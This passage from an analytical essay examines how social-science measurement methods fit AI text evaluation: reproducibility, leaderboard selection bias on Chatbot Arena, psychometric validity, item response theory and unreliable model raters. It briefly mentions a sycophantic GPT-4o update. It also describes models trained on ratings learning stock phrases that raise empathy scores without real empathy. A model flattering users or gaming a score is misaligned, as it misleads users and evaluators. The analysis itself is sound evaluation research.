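ReproHum therefore now corrects and standardises a study before having two groups carry it out. Comparing their results shows how repeatable a well-documented evaluation is, but provides less evidence about whether the original finding was right.

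Other teams repeat evaluations through ReproNLP, an annual shared task that began in 2021. The GEM Workshop on evaluation scheduled the sixth round for 2026. Belz and colleagues report that repeats of the same study can produce very different results, so a single repeat, whether it succeeds or fails, is weak evidence about the original finding.

Researchers also need to define what counts as a successful repeat. Suppose a second team repeated the invented study and got means of 3.4 for system A and 1.5 for system B. Both are about 0.7 points below the original means, so the scores didn't repeat well, but A's lead is still 1.9 points. A developer choosing between the systems would call the repeat a success, but a company that only uses systems scoring above 4 would not. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest stating beforehand the margin of error within which a repeat counts as successful.

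### Recording what raters did

The *Human Evaluation Datasheet*, a form that Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz published in 2021, gives researchers a standard way to record an evaluation. Van Miltenburg and colleagues list 20 questions based on it. Some cover basic facts that papers often omit, such as how the researchers selected the texts, what training raters received and what raters saw on the screen. Others cover details that are easy to overlook, such as whether raters could choose when and how quickly to work.

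Researchers can answer most of these questions before the study starts, so much of a datasheet can also serve as a preregistered plan. Readers can then compare the plan with a datasheet completed after the study to see where the researchers departed from what they intended.

Even when a study is preregistered, another team needs the original replies to repeat its evaluation of generated text, because running the same prompts again may produce different replies and the company may have withdrawn the model. The most useful record would include the prompts, all the replies, the rating page and every individual score with an anonymous code for the rater. Privacy may prevent researchers from publishing some of this, particularly real messages from people in distress.

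### Selective results on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also choose among results before the public sees any of them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, a company can test unreleased versions of a model under false names. It could then release the version with the highest score and leave the others unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used votes recorded from January to March 2025 to count 27 such test versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google.

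Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If N equally good versions each get a score with standard error s, the highest score will on average exceed the true score by

c × s,

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Their margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points by luck.

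In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score is taking advantage of that noise.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing but give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest score among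 50 equally good versions is expected to be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

These calculations cover only luck, but real versions also differ, and the one that wins a private test may be the one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues object that only some companies get the advantage. They saw no private tests by university laboratories and concluded that only certain companies knew about the option. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that anyone may submit models if there is capacity. A policy open to everyone can still benefit large companies more, because they have more versions to test.

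Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena, and LMArena is defending its own site.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

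New votes reduce the bias because they aren't used to choose the winner. But if the published score combined 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, a lucky gain of 11 points would shrink only to about 7. A score based on the new votes alone would remove the bias. Readers could also adjust for luck if they knew how many versions each company had tested, just as they could correct for a researcher having tested five qualities if the researcher reported all five.

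## Where the methods fit generated text and where they fail

The case for using social-science methods on generated text depends on four claims: qualities such as empathy are the kind of thing social scientists measure; the methods work in psychology and education, where they come from; the conditions the methods require hold for language models and their output; and the improvement is worth the effort and expense.

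### Whether a reply has qualities like a person's

Wallach and colleagues, who proposed the four-level framework for getting from a word to a number, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring concepts such as ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. Wallach and colleagues also answer six objections they have heard in conversation.

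| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Current evaluations more or less work, and everyone uses them | They are no longer good enough for systems in wide use, and the field already wants common standards |
| Researchers already think about their assumptions | Then writing them down is little extra work, and other people can check them |
| Researchers already test their measures against labelled data | That covers one narrow kind of validity |
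| AI evaluation isn't social science | People use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring the results is a new kind of social science |
| There is no time or money to consult social scientists | The framework doesn't require it, though it is a good idea when the stakes are high |
| Persuading the field will be a lot of work | Correct, but so would any other change |

The answer about labelled data is convincing, because labels for a quality like empathy are themselves ratings and need checking too. The answer to the first objection is weaker. The known flaws in current evaluations don't show that this framework leads to better decisions. Wallach and colleagues support it with worked examples, not a comparison between teams that did and didn't use it, and they acknowledge that better measurements may not improve how people build or regulate AI systems.

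Whether AI evaluation resembles social science depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Rating a reply is very much like marking an essay, the problem Edgeworth worked on in 1888. In one way, a reply suits Lord and Novick's test theory better than a person does. The theory relies on imagined repetitions of the same measurement, which could teach or tire a person but not a reply, so only the rater has to forget them.

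The traits of a model are harder to measure than the qualities of its replies. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems the tests that psychologists designed for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and the results passed only some of the usual checks. For most models, rewording the statements changed the answers about as often as it did for people, and sexism scores correlated with racism scores (0.47), as psychological theory predicts. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Models with lower sexism scores also tended to use more stereotyped language in reference letters.

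The researchers suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. They measured sexism by counting gendered words in the letters, which is debatable, and compared fewer than 20 models. But Contreras also found that models' descriptions of themselves barely matched how people rated their replies. It seems safer to rate what a model writes than to ask the model about itself.

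### Doubts within psychology

Some psychologists doubt that their field measures anything. Since the 1990s Joel Michell has argued that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities without testing the assumption. Length is a quantity because two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod, but nobody can combine two replies that scored 2 for empathy and get one that deserves a 4. In 1946 S. S. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals according to a rule, a definition that almost any scoring procedure meets. According to Michell, psychologists avoided the problem by adopting this definition.

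No two raters put any pair of the six invented replies in opposite orders, though one rater sometimes sees a tie where another sees a difference. This is some evidence that the replies have an order, but no evidence that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that statistical models such as Rasch's do test whether an attribute is a quantity, but they test this together with other assumptions, so if the data don't fit, at least one assumption is wrong. Michell answered that the evidence for equal units then depends on what the model assumes about errors, which nobody has checked either. Neither side has persuaded the other, but much of the work on generated text doesn't depend on who is right, because a claim that system A's replies are more empathetic than system B's requires only an order. Michell's criticism applies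 in full to a claim that this year's version improved twice as much as last year's, which requires equal units.

Borsboom has also criticised how psychologists think about validity, arguing with Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden in 2004 that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, correlations can't establish validity without an account of how the attribute produces the answers. The more common view is that validity concerns a particular interpretation and use of the scores. American testing organisations set out this view in their joint standards, and Wallach and colleagues broadly share it. Its defenders can point out that a test might meet Borsboom's definition and still be a poor basis for a decision. The definition also excludes formative measures, because their parts aren't effects of the attribute.

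Researchers who study text can test what causes a score more easily than psychologists can. They can delete the sentence that acknowledges someone's grief and see whether the empathy score falls, but psychologists can't simply remove a person's anxiety. Hosking and colleagues similarly varied the tone of models' answers. Such experiments show which features raters respond to, but they can't show that those features amount to empathy, so the definition of empathy still matters.

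Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried made a more practical criticism in *Measurement Schmeasurement* (2020). They describe "questionable measurement practices", which are measurement choices that cast doubt on a study's conclusions, often because researchers don't report them. A researcher might drop some questions, invent a scale for one study, or try several ways of adding up the answers. Malte Elson found that researchers had scored one laboratory test of aggression in more than 150 ways across 130 publications.

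Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes (2020) tested scales that social and personality psychologists commonly use. Nearly 90% looked good on internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha measures. Only 4% passed when the test also covered stability over time, factor structure and measurement invariance. That drop is too large to dismiss, though it is partly a result of strict pass marks, since a scale that has to meet several arbitrary thresholds will often miss one.

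A defender of psychometrics could fairly answer that these findings show psychologists neglecting the methods, and that using the methods exposed the neglect. But this answer changes what is worth borrowing from psychology. Typical practice there includes quickly written scales supported only by an alpha, and evaluations of generated text already have plenty of those. Flake and Fried mostly recommend disclosure. They ask authors to define the construct, justify the measure, say exactly how they calculated scores, and report any changes. Researchers can do all of this without settling whether empathy is a quantity.

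### Too few models, too closely related

Psychometric methods usually need many test-takers who differ from one another and who come from a known population. Language models rarely meet these conditions. The clearest evidence comes from *item response theory*, which test developers use to estimate the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version,

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

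where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If every question has the same a, this is the Rasch model. AI researchers put language models in the place of the people and benchmark questions in the place of the exam. This work therefore concerns right and wrong answers, not ratings of text.

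Ability in this sense differs from accuracy. Suppose two models each answer one of two questions correctly. The first model correctly answers a question with a discrimination of 2, and the second correctly answers one with a discrimination of 0.5. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first gets the higher ability estimate. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that readers will misinterpret such differences unless researchers say what they mean by capability.

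In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well item response theory works when its usual conditions don't hold. AI benchmarks tend to have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. The researchers used realistic question parameters and ability distributions from six well-known benchmarks to simulate answers under three common versions of the theory. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference, and a neural network method of the kind that Zhou, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

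Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and unreliable information about the questions, especially when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Because the simulated answers came from item response models, they were guaranteed to fit the theory's basic assumptions about how ability produces answers, but answers on real benchmarks may not fit them.

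*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little for the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination, which improved when there were more models. One standard program returned no estimates for benchmarks of 2,000 or 5,000 questions, which can happen when nearly every model gives the same answer to a question.

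A long list of models can also include many duplicates and close relatives. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. The researchers estimated the questions' difficulty separately from two random halves of the list, and the estimates correlated at 0.992. But both halves presumably contained models from the same families, so the correlation is little evidence of how difficult the questions would be for a new family.

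Human test-takers can be related too, as pupils from the same school are, and statisticians have methods for dealing with this. Researchers can usually draw the schools from a list, but there is no list of all the models a study is meant to represent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* didn't calculate Cronbach's alpha or run a factor analysis because it was unclear what a proper sample of models would be.

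Item response theory can still be useful for narrower purposes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicted performance from 1–3% of the questions. A developer who wants a shorter test can check such predictions directly, and they can be accurate even if the estimated ability doesn't correspond to anything real inside a model.

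Ratings of generated text have the same shortage whenever the unit of analysis is the system, as in the correlations between 17 summarisation systems described earlier. The shortage is less serious when the unit is the reply, because a researcher can draw hundreds of prompts at random from a defined collection and generate a reply to each. That is a better sample than many psychology studies have.

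### New versions and training targets

Validating a scale takes time, and the results apply to the kind of text that raters judged. Wallach and colleagues advise rechecking validity in each new context, which, taken strictly, could mean repeating the validation for every new model. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days, much faster than anyone could have developed and tested a questionnaire.

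Educational testers partly solve this problem by replacing some exam questions each year and keeping others, so that they can put the scores on one scale. A researcher could likewise mix some old replies into each new round of ratings. If raters score those replies lower than before, they have become stricter, as Chatbot Arena's visitors did. But this method wouldn't detect a new model's faults if the scale doesn't cover them. Recalibrating the German adjective scales, for example, wouldn't make them better at catching factual errors.

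A scale that was valid for a model's replies can also stop being valid after developers train the model on the ratings, even if the scale's wording stays the same. Suppose raters give higher empathy scores to replies that contain a sentence like "That sounds really hard." Before training, the sentence may be a reasonable sign of empathy, because mostly attentive writers use it. Training on the scores teaches the model to include it every time. The scores rise, but the sentence no longer indicates whether the reply shows an understanding of the person's situation.

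Schools face a version of this problem when they teach to the test. The effect is probably stronger for language models, because developers can adjust a model to fit a score over many thousands of examples. Direct evidence is hard to find. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in most model replies is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't show that training on ratings produced it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that training on Chatbot Arena data improved performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%, without similar gains on other benchmarks. A developer might have learned what Arena's visitors want, which is harmless if the score is used only to make claims about those visitors.

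Developers can keep some measures out of training and use them to test the trained model. If empathy scores rise after training, for example, they can ask different raters different questions, or check whether users feel better understood. A gain that appears only on the measure used in training may not reflect greater empathy.

### Model raters

The conditions these methods rely on most clearly fail to hold when a language model does the rating. A model can score the same reply a hundred times for very little money, and neither boredom nor memory of earlier attempts will affect the scores. The scores will often agree, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

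Repetition achieves little, as Sunkavalli's audit of 12 model raters shows. The models scored 977 student essays in Portuguese on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores differed by as much as 219 points, although every model's scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On English essays, each scored by two trained people, the people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and strictest models differed by 15–33%.

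The published variance components allow a decision study like those described earlier. Lasting differences between the models contribute 7,764 to the error variance of one score, and chance differences between repeats contribute 1,877. For m models that each score an essay k times,

typical error = √(7,764/m + 1,877/(m × k)).

One score from one model has a typical error of 98 points. Using ten scores from the same model reduces the error only to 89, while using one score from each of three models reduces it to 57. These errors are measured against the average of many such models, which could itself be wrong.

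In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a September 2026 comparison that did use generated text, Tiwari (2026) also found high consistency with low accuracy. Nine people and two small models scored 300 replies from 0 to 100. When the models scored each reply three times, Llama 3 8B gave the same score every time for 97% of the replies, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively.

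The study is weak evidence about current systems because both raters are small, older models and the replies came from a version of GPT-2, which is older still. The human scores also agreed surprisingly well. Scores from any two of the nine people correlated at 0.97 on average, far above the agreement between individual raters in most of the studies described earlier. The replies may have differed very obviously in quality, or the raters may not have been fully independent. Either way, a model can repeat its own scores almost perfectly and still disagree with people.

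Some kinds of consistency can help identify inaccurate raters. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) is a preregistered study of 189 interviews with people, so the texts were human speech. Lin combined 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 model raters, then compared their scores with the participants' own answers to a standard depression questionnaire. The raters' internal consistency was high (median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91) but had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.02). Accuracy correlated much more strongly with agreement between differently worded versions of the same request (0.71) and between repeated runs with random sampling (0.76). Unstable raters were often inaccurate, so a repeat test can help rule some out, but it can't show that the stable ones are accurate.

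The choice of model explained 30% of the variance in Lin's scores, and lasting differences between the participants explained 10.5%. Of two models that ranked participants about equally well, one would have flagged 24 of every 100 people as probably depressed and the other 80. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. Lin repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews and got similar results. Larger models ranked the participants better but were no better at flagging the right number.

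*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on social media comments that people had written. The models answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The questions come from a hate speech scale that other researchers had developed with a many-facet Rasch model and 11,143 human raters. The models put the comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.92, but all nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater.

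The models' ratings also agreed closely on some questions whose answer options didn't work. For the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, yet the thresholds between the options were out of order. On a working scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more extreme comment than moving up to "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that a scale's validity for people may not carry over to models. The disordered thresholds are weak support for this, because the scale's original developers had also merged the options for the same questions after human raters used them badly. The different levels of strictness are better evidence. Some weaknesses may shrink as models improve, since reversing the order of the questions had a significant effect only on the four least capable models.

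Messing's study is the most relevant to current practice because it covers text generated by recent systems. Three model raters judged the safety of 141 replies from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Differences connected with the choice of rater accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result, while chance differences between repeats accounted for less than 0.5%.

Messing also had model raters judge 4,676 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. A conventional 95% margin of error ignores the choice of rater and wording. In simulations with 100 comparisons, such margins were reasonably accurate. With 2,000 comparisons they contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the opinion of one model with one set of instructions. "Correct" here means the average of the three model raters across five wordings, so wider margins would fix the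 overconfidence without showing that the models judge as people do. (MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark, paid for the work.)

### What the checks cost

Careful human evaluation can be expensive. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people mark every factual error in computer-written basketball reports that averaged 289 words. Checking a report took 20 to 30 minutes. Three workers checked each one for $8 apiece plus a 20% fee, or about $29 per text, so 100 texts from each of two systems would cost $5,760. Finding workers also took effort, since only four of the 18 people who attempted the qualifying task passed. *Generation Challenges* (2021) later used the procedure on 90 texts, again at about $20 an hour.

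Rating empathy is quicker. Under the preregistered plan outlined earlier, 12 people each read 200 replies and 16 check replies. At two minutes per reply and $20 an hour, the work would cost about $1,700 before fees. Most of that pays for raters' time that a study with a vague question would also need. Using three specific statements instead of the word "empathy" adds a few seconds per reply, and writing the definition might take an afternoon.

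Researchers who use model raters can add several checks for little money. The table shows the measured benefits.

| Step | Result | Texts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a model's average using 10 human-scored texts | Typical error fell from 191 to 167 points out of 1,000 | Student essays | Sunkavalli |
| Correct it using 100 human-scored texts | Typical error fell to 160 | Student essays | Sunkavalli |
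| Reset the cut-off using 40 labelled cases | Disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20% | Interviews with people | Lin |
| Score 20 fixed texts again after a version change | At least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five changes studied | Student essays | Sunkavalli |
| Use three models and three wordings instead of one of each | Standard error fell by 49%, for nine times as many calls | AI replies | Messing |

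Ten human scores gave more than three-quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. Sunkavalli's advice to use 30 to 100 is still sensible, because any set of ten may be unrepresentative. The 20-text check is also worthwhile. One version change shifted scores by 133 points, which a school could have mistaken for a sudden decline in its students' writing. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 texts.

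None of these steps makes a model rater accurate. A typical error of 160 points is still large. In Lin's study, resetting the cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but about 30% of the participants met the questionnaire's threshold, so a rater that flagged nobody would have been correct for about 70% of them. Sunkavalli and Lin tested these corrections after seeing their main results, so the figures are exploratory. Only Messing's row comes from generated text. On the Arena comparisons, averaging over models and wordings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when the models gave scores, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between the replies directly.

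For human raters, the easiest steps are to write a definition, ask specific questions, run a small pilot, and publish every individual score with an anonymous rater code. The evidence for these steps is weaker than their popularity suggests. Howcroft and Rieser's detailed instructions and Popp and colleagues' interviews both seem to have helped, but nobody seems to have compared whole evaluations with and without these steps to see which led to better decisions about a model. Still, the steps take so little effort that they would be worthwhile even if they only prevented an occasional mistake.

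Trials that follow users over time and confirmatory factor analysis on new raters both cost far more. A team choosing between two drafts of a chatbot's greeting doesn't need either, but a company that says its chatbot comforts patients better than doctors do should pay for at least the trial.

Even steps that need few resources may not spread on their own. Gehrmann and colleagues blame mismatched incentives, since researchers get more credit for a new model than for evaluating it carefully. They checked 66 papers on text generation against 29 recommended practices and found that the papers followed them 27% of the time on average.
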